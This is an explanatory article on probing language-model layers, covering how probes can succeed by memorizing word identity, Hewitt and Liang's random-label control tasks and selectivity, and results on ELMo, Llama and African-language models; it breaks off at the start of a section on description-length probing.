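# Testing whether a language model's layers encode more about a concept than the word itself reveals

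## How a probe can succeed by recognizing the word

A language model turns text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors from one layer to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the layer encodes the property. They worked out most of the method between 2016 and 2019, on models that are now obsolete, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

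The usual conclusion can be wrong because most words have the same label in nearly every sentence. "Cat", for example, is almost always a noun. A probe that recognizes the word can recall its label from training, and so score well even on a layer that encodes nothing about nouns as such. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask whether the layer encodes linguistic structure, "or has the probe just learned the task?" Hewitt's explainer of the same year, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to training a network to classify a camera's pictures, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify.

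### From text to hidden states

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a token is one occurrence of it in a text. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four word types, because "the" occurs twice.

Current models split text into units that are often smaller than words. A common way to choose the units is byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington lecture slides *Tokenization* describe step by step. The algorithm starts with single characters as its vocabulary. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large collection of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the designer chose. Frequent words end up as single units, while rare ones stay in pieces. *Subword Tokenization*, a set of course slides from 2025, gives the example of "skibidi", which is split into seven separate letters.

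Labels like "noun" apply to whole words, so when a model splits a word into several pieces, researchers must choose how to represent it as one vector. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used the vector of the last piece, while *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) averaged the vectors of all the pieces.

The model starts by looking up each vocabulary entry of the text in a table and copying out that entry's row. This row is a vector called the static embedding, or layer 0. It is the same for "run" in "a morning run" and in "they run", so it does not indicate whether the word is being used as a noun or a verb.

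The layers above change that. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds two things to the vector at every position: an attention output, which brings in material from other positions, and the output of a small feed-forward network, which transforms what is already there. The result at a given position and layer is the hidden state. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write it as a running sum:

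h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Here h_0 is the static embedding and h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ. The static embedding is a term in the sum that makes up h_ℓ at every layer, although later additions may obscure it. This helps explain why a probe can often recover the word from a hidden state.

How much of the sentence a word's hidden state reflects depends on the kind of model. In an encoder such as BERT (2018), attention uses the words on both sides. In a decoder-only model, the kind behind today's chatbots, attention uses only the word itself and the ones before it, so the hidden state reflects only those.

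### Training a probe and scoring it

The researcher takes sentences in which people have marked the correct label for every word, runs them through the model, and saves the hidden states. Training then adjusts the probe's parameters, but not the model's, to make the correct labels more probable.

A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the hidden state and A has one row of weights per label. Each label's score is its row multiplied by h, plus its entry in b, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more intermediate layers between the hidden state and the scores, which lets it combine features in ways a weighted sum cannot. The researcher chooses its size. Li and Subramani used 64 intermediate units, while Hewitt and Liang used up to 1,000.

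The researcher scores the probe on sentences it did not see in training, and accuracy is the share of tokens it labels correctly. The researcher then trains a new probe on each later layer and plots accuracy against depth. Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, however. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) points out that substantial overlap in vocabulary is unavoidable when both sets are made of full sentences, so the ordinary test does little to catch a probe that has only learned a word list.

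Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for inflection, meaning features like plural or past tense. In English, the linear probes' accuracy stayed close to 0.9–1.0 at every depth. But "cats" is plural in any sentence, so these accuracies alone don't show how much the probes rely on the rest of the sentence.

### What a high score may reflect

Suppose a probe gets 95% of parts of speech right. The simplest explanation is that it has memorized a label for each word type without learning a rule that carries over to other words. Even a linear probe can memorize many words this way. In a space of d dimensions, up to d words can have linearly independent vectors, and for any labels assigned to those words, there is a matrix A that produces those labels. An MLP probe can memorize even more.

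*Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates the problem with an invented language that has three parts of speech. The model's representation marks them with only two symbols, so a probe given those symbols alone cannot tell all three apart. If the representation also includes each word's identity, the probe can learn which words take which label and separate all three classes. Accuracy rises, and a reader would credit the model with a distinction that the probe learned entirely from its training labels.

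A probe can exploit lexical information, which is everything that token identity alone reveals about the label, by memorizing the label of each word. It can also generalize to new words. Words used in similar ways tend to have similar static embeddings, so a probe trained on "cat" and "dog" may well classify "hamster" as a noun even if that word was not in its training data. The probe has then learned a general rule, but one that doesn't use the sentence around the word.

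Context information is what the hidden state tells about the label beyond token identity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use the word "love", which may be a noun or a verb. In "love is blind" it is a noun, and only the other words show it. (A decoder-only model has not yet read "is blind" when it computes the hidden state at "love", so there the clue comes too late for a probe at that position.)

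Some context information is very simple. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that English nouns tend to follow determiners and adjectives. A layer that recorded only "the previous word was *the*" would therefore help a probe identify "run" as a noun, even though recording that word would not amount to analyzing the sentence.

The stronger claim is that the layers encode compositional information, which is context information that depends on how the words combine and not only on which words are nearby. "Love" is the object in "greed can blind love", an example from Pimentel and colleagues, and the subject in the reversed sentence, "love can blind greed". An unordered list of its neighbours is the same for both sentences, so it can't distinguish them. A probe could still get both right with the rule "the first word is the subject", so showing composition takes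 more care than showing that context matters.

These four explanations overlap. Memorization draws on lexical information, and compositional encoding is a kind of context information. A working probe probably combines them, using the word "run" to narrow the options to noun or verb and a neighbouring "the" to decide between them. Only the boundary between lexical and context information can be calculated exactly.

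### One hundred tokens

Here is an invented text of 100 tokens with only four word types. We assume that the training text has the same proportions. The lookup baseline gives each word type its most frequent training label and ignores everything else.

| Word type | Tokens | True labels | Lookup answer | Correct | Uncertainty left once the word is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 | 40 determiners | determiner | 40 | 0 bits |
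| cat | 20 | 20 nouns | noun | 20 | 0 bits |
| run | 20 | 12 verbs, 8 nouns | verb | 12 | 0.97 bits |
| love | 20 | 10 verbs, 10 nouns | either one | 10 | 1 bit |
| All | 100 | 40 determiners, 38 nouns, 22 verbs | | 82 | 0.39 bits on average |

The lookup baseline scores 82%, the highest accuracy possible on this text using the word type alone. A probe that also scores 82% may have used only the word, but one that scores 92% must have used context, because it got at least ten more tokens of "run" and "love" right than the lookup did.

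Real English is similar. Jurafsky and Martin report that 86% of the word types in a *Wall Street Journal* corpus have only one part of speech. The other 14% are common words that make up 55% of the tokens ("back" can take six different labels), but one label usually dominates. A lookup baseline that gives each word its most frequent label is therefore right about 92% of the time, while people and the best systems reach about 97%. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo, a model from 2018, so context would have to account for roughly five points above the baseline.

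Accuracy is a blunt measure, because it counts only the top guess. Entropy measures the whole of the uncertainty, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For the label Y it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Determiners make up 0.40 of the tokens, nouns 0.38 and verbs 0.22, so the entropy of the label is about 0.53 + 0.53 + 0.48 = 1.54 bits. This is the uncertainty about a random token's label before seeing the word.

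Once the word type, W, is known, no uncertainty remains about the label, Y, for "the" and "cat". The labels for "run" split 12 to 8, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and those for "love" split evenly, which leaves 1 bit. Each of these two words makes up a fifth of the text, so the average remaining uncertainty, H(Y|W), is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.39 bits. Token identity accounts for the other 1.15 bits.

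With R for the hidden state, the general rule is

I(Y;R,W) = I(Y;W) + I(Y;R|W)

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the label and the pair of hidden state and word type, which measures how much the two together reduce uncertainty about the label. I(Y;W) is the reduction from the word type alone, or the lexical information. I(Y;R|W) is the further reduction from the hidden state once the word type is known, or the context information. The rule follows from the definitions. The first term on the right is H(Y) − H(Y|W) and the second is H(Y|W) − H(Y|R,W), so adding them cancels H(Y|W) and leaves H(Y) − H(Y|R,W), which is the left-hand side.

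In the invented text, the word provides 1.15 bits of information about the label, I(Y;W), and leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty. The information the hidden state adds, I(Y;R|W), therefore cannot exceed 0.39 bits. It reaches that limit only if the hidden state determines the label of every "run" and every "love".

If the text contained only "the" and "cat", the word type would determine every label, so H(Y|W) would be zero. I(Y;R|W) would then also be zero for any layer of any model, however much of the sentence the layer encodes. A probe could score 100% at every depth without giving evidence of context information, because there would be no uncertainty left for context to remove. In the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, the word type determines the label for 45% of the tokens. In the extreme case, a concept's label never varies for a given word, and learning anything about context requires finding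 words whose label does vary.

Comparing a probe's score with the lookup baseline can also understate what a layer encodes. Suppose a layer marks each token as "verb" or "not a verb" and retains nothing else, not even which word it is. A probe does best by labeling the 22 verbs correctly and calling the remaining 78 tokens determiners, which is right for 40 of them. It scores 62%, twenty points below the lookup baseline, even though the layer resolves every ambiguous case for someone who knows the word and so supplies the full 0.39 bits. Hewitt and colleagues describe a similar representation to show why simply comparing two scores can mislead.

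### What a layer holds and what a probe can read

That layer is artificial because it has lost the word. Pimentel and colleagues argued that real hidden states keep it. If no two hidden states are exactly alike, each one belongs to a single position in a single sentence, so in principle one can recover the word from it. They treated this uniqueness as a mild assumption for BERT. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for decoder-only models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. With probability one over the random starting weights, and after any finite number of ordinary training steps, two different inputs give different hidden states at the last token. Exceptions require deliberate choices, such as giving two vocabulary entries exactly the same embedding. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an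 Empty Middle* (2026) applies the result to a single layer in the middle of the network.

Every position in a decoder-only model is the last token of the text up to that point, so its hidden state R determines the word W there and everything before it. Adding W to R therefore provides no new information, and I(Y;R,W) = I(Y;R). Such a hidden state always contains the 1.15 bits of lexical information about Y.

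If every layer preserves the text so far, then every layer has the same mutual information with the label, and that measure cannot distinguish between layers. Pimentel and colleagues accept this. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and a probe finding the structure, so they recommend using the most accurate probe available, and they doubt that probing reveals much about a representation. Hewitt and colleagues answer that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. They propose measuring usable information instead, which is how much a particular family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract.

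Hewitt and colleagues seem right about what people want from a layer-by-layer comparison. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly separates whether the input can be recovered from how hard it is to compute. It proves that a text's hidden states have only one correct reconstruction, though computing it efficiently is difficult. Li and Subramani's linear probes recovered a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") with accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers and lower accuracy in deeper ones. For the decoder-only models among the 25 they tested, the proof implies that the deeper layers still encode the word, so the drop in accuracy means that the word has become harder for a linear probe to read.

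The identity holds exactly for mutual information but only loosely for usable information, which is what a limited probe can extract. Even when the word type determines the label, a linear probe may do better on a deep layer than on the static embedding, because the layers in between have made the nouns linearly separable. This gain shows that the label is easier to extract from the deep layer, but it isn't evidence that the layer encodes information from the context.

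### Three tests, three questions

A single accuracy figure combines all of these effects, and researchers have three main ways to separate them. The first is to give every word type a fixed random label, so that "cat" might always count as a determiner. If the probe learns these labels about as well as the real ones, it can memorize, and its score on the real labels should count for less. The second is to train the same kind of probe on static embeddings, which shows whether the layer adds anything beyond the word's own vector. In the invented text, such a probe cannot exceed 82%. The third is to keep some word types out of training and test the probe on them, since it has no stored label for a word it wasn't trained on.

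The three tests can give different results. A probe may label new words correctly using a rule it learned from the static embeddings, yet do no better on a deeper layer. Another may have ample capacity to memorize words and still classify "run" correctly in both its uses, which a list with one label per word could not do. None of the three tests can distinguish composition from a cue in a neighbouring word. Doing so requires keeping the word the same while changing the sentence around it.

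## Random labels for word types

Hewitt and Liang devised the control task to measure how much a probe can achieve just by recognizing words. They assign each word type a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so the probe has no other way to learn the labels.

### Building the control task

Hewitt and Liang worked with the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text in which every token has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. To build a control task for it, a researcher would do the following:

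1. Count what share of the tokens has each tag.
2. For every word type, draw one tag at random, using those shares as the probabilities.
3. Replace the real tag of every token, in both the training and the test sentences, with the tag drawn for its word type.
4. Train a new probe, with the same design and settings, to predict the new tags from the same hidden states.
5. Subtract the new probe's test accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags.

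The result is the selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In the invented text of 100 tokens, "run" was a verb 12 times and a noun 8 times. If "run" is randomly assigned the label "determiner", all 20 of its tokens get that label, whatever the sentence. The same goes for the other three words, so a lookup table can score 100% on the control task but at most 82% on the real one, and its selectivity would be −18 points. Selectivity can be negative because random labels never depend on context, which makes them easier than real labels in that respect.

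Drawing labels in their real proportions keeps the mix similar in the two tasks, so guessing a common label works about equally well in both. Hewitt and Liang add that the exact distribution isn't crucial. The match is only approximate because a few words make up much of any text. In the invented text, the label drawn for "the" will cover at least 40 of the 100 tokens. This is a good reason to repeat the draw several times and average the results.

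### Why the labels are both fixed and random

Fixing the random label for each word type gives the probe something to memorize that will still be correct in the test sentences. If every token got a new random label instead, nothing in the training sentences would help with the test sentences, and every probe would score at chance. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, included a task with random labels of this second kind when they probed models that forecast numerical series. Accuracy never rose above 26.4%, about chance, at any layer of the four models they checked. Such a task is a useful check on the experimental pipeline, since a higher score would suggest that test labels had leaked into training, but it can't distinguish a probe that memorizes well from one that memorizes badly.

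The labels also have to be random. If every animal word had one label and every tool word another, a probe might score well partly because the model's training had already grouped animal words together in that layer. No model can have learned random labels in advance. And because each word's label is drawn independently, knowing the labels of "cat" and "dog" does not help predict the label of "hamster", so the probe has to learn every word separately.

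To predict a control label correctly, the probe must identify the word from the hidden state and output the label paired with that word in training. Control accuracy therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe, and it falls if the word is hard to identify from the hidden state. This complicates comparisons between layers, including the two layers of ELMo.

Researchers have adapted the method to shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the control tasks gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles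 the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the success rate there but randomizes which states are labeled successes. Selectivity was measured as a difference in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes at the layers studied had positive selectivity, averaging 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B, so they must have detected something other than position.

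### A version for sentence structure

Some probing tasks have no fixed list of labels. In dependency edge prediction, the probe predicts the position in the sentence of each word's head, which is the word it grammatically depends on. In "the cat saw the dog", both nouns depend on "saw", and each "the" depends on the noun that follows it.

Drawing a random position for each word type wouldn't work, because a five-word sentence has no position 12. Hewitt and Liang draw a rule instead, choosing with equal probability among these:

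- attach the word to itself
- attach it to the first word of the sentence
- attach it to the last word of the sentence

Suppose "the" and "dog" both draw the first-word rule and "cat" draws the self rule. Then "dog" and both tokens of "the" attach to position 1, and "cat" attaches to its own position, 2. These links don't form a proper parse tree, but this doesn't affect the comparison because Hewitt and Liang score each word separately in the real task too. They don't score the root of the sentence ("saw" here).

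The simplest probe for this task is bilinear. It scores word j as the head of word i by computing h_jᵀAh_i, where h_i and h_j are the words' hidden states and A is a learned matrix. A softmax then turns the scores for all positions into probabilities. An MLP probe passes the same two vectors through intermediate layers. Both probes score a pair using only those two vectors, so to apply the control task's first-word rule, they must recognize words and also tell from a vector whether it belongs to the first word.

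### The highest possible control score

A probe can't memorize a label for a word that never appears in its training sentences. This sets a limit on control accuracy. Let s be the share of test tokens whose word types occurred in training, and let c be the accuracy of guessing. At best, the probe gets every token of the seen words right. The labels of the unseen words are independent of everything in the training data, so for those it can only guess. The ceiling is therefore

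s + (1 − s) × c

If 95% of the test tokens belong to seen types and guessing is right 10% of the time, the ceiling is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.955, or 95.5%. In a test set of 1,000 tokens, that means labeling all 950 tokens of seen types correctly, plus 5 of the remaining 50.

*TnT*, a paper on a statistical part-of-speech tagger, reports that 2.9% of the tokens in a Penn Treebank test set were unknown words. If guesses on those words are again right 10% of the time, the ceiling on this real corpus would be roughly 97.4%. Hewitt and Liang divided the corpus differently, so their ceiling may be somewhat higher or lower.

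The ceiling matters because lowering s also lowers the control score, and so raises selectivity, even if the probe is no worse at memorizing. If no test word appears in training, s is zero, the ceiling is chance, and selectivity is the real accuracy minus chance. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the characters in a word, leaves out control tasks because it tests its probes only on new words, where memorized labels do not help.

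Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, computed selectivity for probes of two models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points during training. Some of the probes predicted how common a token or a short sequence of tokens is. For the matching control tasks, they gave each token, pair or triple a random value and tested the probe only on ones missing from its training data, so it could not memorize the values it was tested on. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe explains, which falls below zero if its predictions are worse than always giving the average. The control probes had negative R² throughout, and subtracting a negative number from the real probe's R² made selectivity higher than that R². For part of speech and their other classification tasks, the training and test texts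 shared word types, so the control probes could score well by memorizing.

### Linear and MLP probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on the first layer of ELMo, an older recurrent network. They trained probes on up to 39,832 Penn Treebank sentences and measured accuracy on the development set, a part of the corpus not used for training. They compared linear and bilinear probes with MLPs that had one (MLP-1) or two (MLP-2) intermediate layers of 1,000 units each by default.

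The table gives real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, in that order. Small discrepancies in the subtraction come from rounding.

| Task and probe | Default settings | With 0.4 dropout | Settings picked using selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP-1 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
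| Part of speech, MLP-2 | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Dependency, MLP-1 | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Dependency, MLP-2 | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

On part of speech, the default linear probe scores 97.2% and MLP-1 scores 97.3%. But MLP-1 also gets 92.8% of the random labels right, probably within a few points of the ceiling, while the linear probe gets 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the MLP's extra tenth of a point may come from its greater flexibility rather than from anything in ELMo. Even the linear probe memorizes a lot, since 71.2% is far better than guessing among 45 tags.

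The results for dependency edges are harder to interpret. The default MLP-1 beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points on the real task, but its accuracy is even higher on the random rules than on real grammar. Still, the MLPs' advantage may not be only memorization. Hewitt and Liang found that MLP-2 still had the highest real accuracy after they chose settings for selectivity, at 92.8% against 91.0% for the bilinear probe. They think ELMo may encode some syntactic information that a bilinear function can't extract, in which case an MLP is the right probe despite its lower selectivity.

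(The running text of their paper gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's default selectivity. The table of results has 16.7 only for the version with dropout, and the paper's later comparison of layers gives 6.7 for a default bilinear probe on the same layer. The default figure is therefore almost certainly 6.6.)

Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes on part of speech. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", where the corpus counts "rental" as an adjective. The linear probes were better at names like "Environmental Systems Co.", where the MLPs tended to mislabel "Systems" as a plural proper noun. They suspect the MLPs separately pick up signs that a word is plural and signs that it is a name, then combine them. If so, a flexible probe can assemble a category that the layer doesn't mark.

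Li and Subramani found a similar pattern in newer models. Halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, their linear probe identified inflection with 97.4% accuracy and a selectivity of 48.2 points, compared with 97.7% and 41.4 points for an MLP. The MLP had only 64 units, which may partly explain why the selectivity gap is smaller than on ELMo. But halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP was more selective, at 64.7 points against 58.9.

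### Making a probe more selective

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of restricting their probes, hoping to reduce memorization without losing accuracy on the real task.

Making the probe smaller worked well. A linear probe with a rank limit of 10 has to compress the hidden state into ten numbers before predicting one of the 45 tags. An MLP with ten intermediate units faces a similar bottleneck. Shrinking MLP-1 to ten units lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 12.2 points on the control task. (The figure of ten units comes from the caption of the results table, but the text says 45.) A probe with a narrow bottleneck can evidently learn real tags much more easily than thousands of arbitrary assignments. MLPs with hundreds of units, which were common at the time, were far larger than the task required.

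They also cut the training data to 4,000 sentences and then to 400. Selectivity on part of speech rose, which they interpret as a sign that the real task needs fewer examples than the random one. A lower ceiling on random-label accuracy probably accounts for some of the increase. A smaller training set contains fewer word types, so more of the test words are new, and no probe can predict their random labels except by chance. If the share of seen tokens fell from 97% to 80%, for example, the ceiling would drop by more than 15 points with no change in the probe's capacity. On dependency edges, less data also considerably reduced accuracy on the real task.

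Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, could produce probes that were both accurate and selective, especially on dependency edges, but only at the right strength. Hewitt and Liang tested strengths from 0.01 to 10 and saw no obvious way to choose one in advance.

Dropout was the most common way to restrain probes at the time. At each training step, it sets a random part of the probe's input to zero, and in MLPs it does the same to the intermediate values. In part-of-speech tagging, it made both MLPs slightly less selective. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, also made little difference in part-of-speech tagging, though it helped MLPs predict dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang tried limits as low as 1,500 steps, compared with the default of 100,000.

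Both techniques are meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, which may be why they did so little here. A probe that memorizes "run → determiner" also labels "run" correctly in the test sentences, so this memorization creates no gap for them to narrow.

Dropout helped the simpler probes. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, more than twice the 7.9 of the version Hewitt and Liang chose using control tasks. Their version was slightly more accurate on the real task, at 91.0% against 90.4% with dropout. These selectivity figures come from their own table and contradict their statement that their chosen settings gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases.

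### What follows from high selectivity

Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Some steps in the reasoning behind this claim are more secure than others.

Because the control task's labels are random, a probe can beat chance on the task only by memorizing them.

Researchers then use the control score to estimate how much the probe could have memorized on the real task. This assumes that real labels are about as hard to memorize as random ones. The assumption is reasonable, since both tasks use the same hidden states, words and probe design, but it can fail. If most nouns lie close together in the vector space, the probe can classify them with one general boundary and use its remaining capacity to memorize exceptions. A probe that can memorize a thousand random labels might then memorize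 a thousand irregular words, and memorization would contribute more to its real score than the control score suggests.

If the assumption holds, memorization can't explain all of the probe's accuracy on the real labels. ELMo's linear probe could recall random labels for about 71% of the tokens but got 97% of the real ones right. Much of the difference must come from rules that hold across many words and that a linear probe can apply to the hidden states. In this sense, the layer encodes something about part of speech.

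A selective probe may use only lexical information, such as similarities between static embeddings, so its selectivity doesn't show that the layer encodes anything about the context. Li and Subramani's results include a likely example. Their linear probe for inflection had a selectivity of 34.8 points at 0% depth in BERT Base, where the hidden state has taken in little or nothing from the rest of the sentence.

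A probe with low selectivity can still use context. On ELMo, the default linear probe (selectivity 26.0) and MLP-1 (selectivity 4.5) both beat the lookup baseline's 92% by about five points, so both used information that a word list can't supply. MLP-1's low selectivity shows that it could have memorized a great deal, but not that it did or that the layer lacks context information.

Wang and colleagues found that selectivity was negative throughout the training of both Pythia models for two properties that depend heavily on the sentence. These were dependency length, which is the distance and direction from a word to its head, and dependency depth, which is the number of links between a word and the root of the sentence. Wang and colleagues explain that a linear probe can easily read the word from the hidden state, which makes random labels easy to learn, while the real labels depend more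 on context than on the word. A score that goes negative on such properties can't measure context information. Measuring it requires holding the word fixed, as the quantity I(Y;R|W) does, and selectivity never does this.

### Part of speech in six African languages

In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for MasakhaPOS, a collection of part-of-speech data for African languages. Following Hewitt and Liang, they drew a tag for each word from the real tag distribution. They applied an MLP probe with 50 intermediate units to every layer of seven encoder models with between 126 million and 550 million parameters. When a model split a word into pieces, they used the vector of the first piece.

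The table shows the lowest and highest selectivity among the seven models, in percentage points, taking each model at its best layer.

| Language | Lowest | Highest | Model with the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | −0.82 | 7.62 | AfroXLMR-large |
| Hausa | 9.76 | 26.55 | AfroLM |
| Swahili | 16.39 | 23.64 | AfroLM |
| Naija Pidgin | 14.55 | 27.28 | AfroLM |
| Luganda | 18.85 | 27.98 | AfroLM |
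| isiXhosa | 30.87 | 43.13 | Nguni-XLMR-large |

Aduah and Meyer conclude that the models reliably encode syntactic roles in every language except Igbo. They attribute the low Igbo scores to the small amount of text from its language family in the models' training data.

The differences between languages are hard to interpret, though, because the highest possible control score may differ too. IsiXhosa often expresses a lot of grammar in a single long word, so a text contains many different word forms, and more of the test words are likely to be missing from the training sentences. That would lower the control score and raise selectivity regardless of what the models encode. Using only the first piece of each word could lower the control score further, since many long words begin with the same prefix and the probe would find them harder to tell apart. Without knowing the share of test tokens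 in each language whose words appeared in training, we can't tell how much of the gap between Igbo and isiXhosa comes from the models.

Comparing models within one language is safer because the words and the amount of training data are the same. AfroXLMR-large, a version of the multilingual model XLM-R-large trained further on 17 African languages, had selectivity 2 to 7 points higher than the original in all six languages. This fits Aduah and Meyer's view that the extra training improved what the model encodes about these languages. But the extra training could also have raised selectivity by making individual words harder to recognize from the hidden states, which would lower the control score.

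For their other two problems, Aduah and Meyer compared the trained models with untrained networks instead of building control tasks. In named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organizations, a name can span several words, and it isn't obvious how to assign random labels to spans. (Wang and colleagues avoided this by labelling each word of a name separately.) In news classification, each article has a single topic, so the individual words have no labels to randomize.

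## Comparing layers that reveal the word to different degrees

Researchers usually train probes on several layers to find which one encodes a concept best. Control accuracy depends partly on how easily a probe can read the word, so selectivity can be higher at a deeper layer even if that layer encodes nothing more about the concept.

### Two layers of ELMo

ELMo starts from a static vector for each word, computed from its letters, and passes it through two recurrent layers that read the sentence in both directions. Several early studies found that part-of-speech probes do slightly better on layer 1 than on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang trained the same default probes on both layers and found the same small difference in accuracy, but the probes on layer 2 were clearly more selective.

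The table gives real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, in that order. Hewitt and Liang report real accuracy and selectivity, and control accuracy is the difference between them. Proj0 is an untrained network, discussed below.

| Task and probe | Proj0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 96.3 / 75.7 / 20.6 | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 96.6 / 65.2 / 31.4 |
| Part of speech, MLP-1 | 97.1 / 95.5 / 1.6 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.0 / 88.2 / 8.8 |
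| Dependency, bilinear | 79.9 / 84.2 / −4.3 | 89.7 / 83.0 / 6.7 | 84.5 / 78.3 / 6.2 |
| Dependency, MLP-1 | 86.5 / 95.5 / −9.0 | 92.5 / 93.5 / −1.0 | 89.5 / 88.1 / 1.4 |

Any change in selectivity splits into two parts:

change in selectivity = change in real accuracy − change in control accuracy

Between the layers, the linear part-of-speech probe's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on real parts of speech and by 6.0 points on the control's random labels. Selectivity therefore rose by 5.4 points, entirely because the probe got worse at predicting the random labels.

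Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use the word itself as a clue to its part of speech, and that this clue is harder to get from layer 2. If so, the probe on layer 1 gets some of its accuracy from recognizing words, while the probe on layer 2 relies more on an abstract category such as "noun". Layer 1's 0.6-point lead would then be poor evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

But the word may simply be harder to read from layer 2. Suppose we moved layer 1's noun vectors closer together, and did the same with its verb vectors, while keeping every vector on the same side of the noun–verb boundary. A probe would then be less accurate at telling "cat" from "dog", so control accuracy would fall. Real accuracy would stay about the same, so selectivity would rise, even though the altered vectors contain no new information about parts of speech.

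The ELMo results are consistent with both accounts. Layer 2 reveals less about the word than layer 1 does, yet the probe on it gets 96.6% right, so something else in the layer must be nearly sufficient. But layer 1 may contain the same information, and accuracy there is just as high. The layer 2 probe also gets 65.2% of random labels right, so it can still recognize many words.

The results for dependency edges are weaker. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 was more selective for all their probes, but the bilinear probe's selectivity fell from 6.7 on layer 1 to 6.2 on layer 2, because its real accuracy dropped by 5.2 points and its control accuracy by only 4.7. There is no sign of a gain, though the half-point drop is probably noise, since two of their tables give 89.0% and 89.7% for what appears to be the same bilinear probe on layer 1.

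### An untrained network as a baseline

Proj0 feeds ELMo's static word vectors through an untrained recurrent network with random weights, which still blends each word's vector with those of its neighbours. A linear probe on Proj0 reaches 96.3% on part of speech, only 0.3 points below layer 2 of the trained model, and the MLP does slightly better on Proj0 than on layer 2. Accuracy alone might therefore suggest that training added nothing about parts of speech to layer 2.

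The linear probe's control accuracy, the share of random labels it gets right, is 75.7% on Proj0 and 65.2% on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on layer 2 can't rely on word identity the way probes on Proj0 do, and must use properties that emerged in training. "Can't" is too strong, given that the probe still gets 65.2% on layer 2, but this comparison supports their view better than the one between layers 1 and 2. The word is much harder to read from layer 2 than from Proj0, yet the linear probe is no less accurate on the real task. Something in layer 2 makes up for the lost information about the word, and it probably came from training.

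Hewitt and Liang also cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman, *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, which reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify nearby words and found that they did best on untrained networks. When part-of-speech probes were given less training data, they did clearly better on trained networks than on untrained ones.

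### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states for a text, but only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every label.

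If both sides already had the same trained probe, the cost would be

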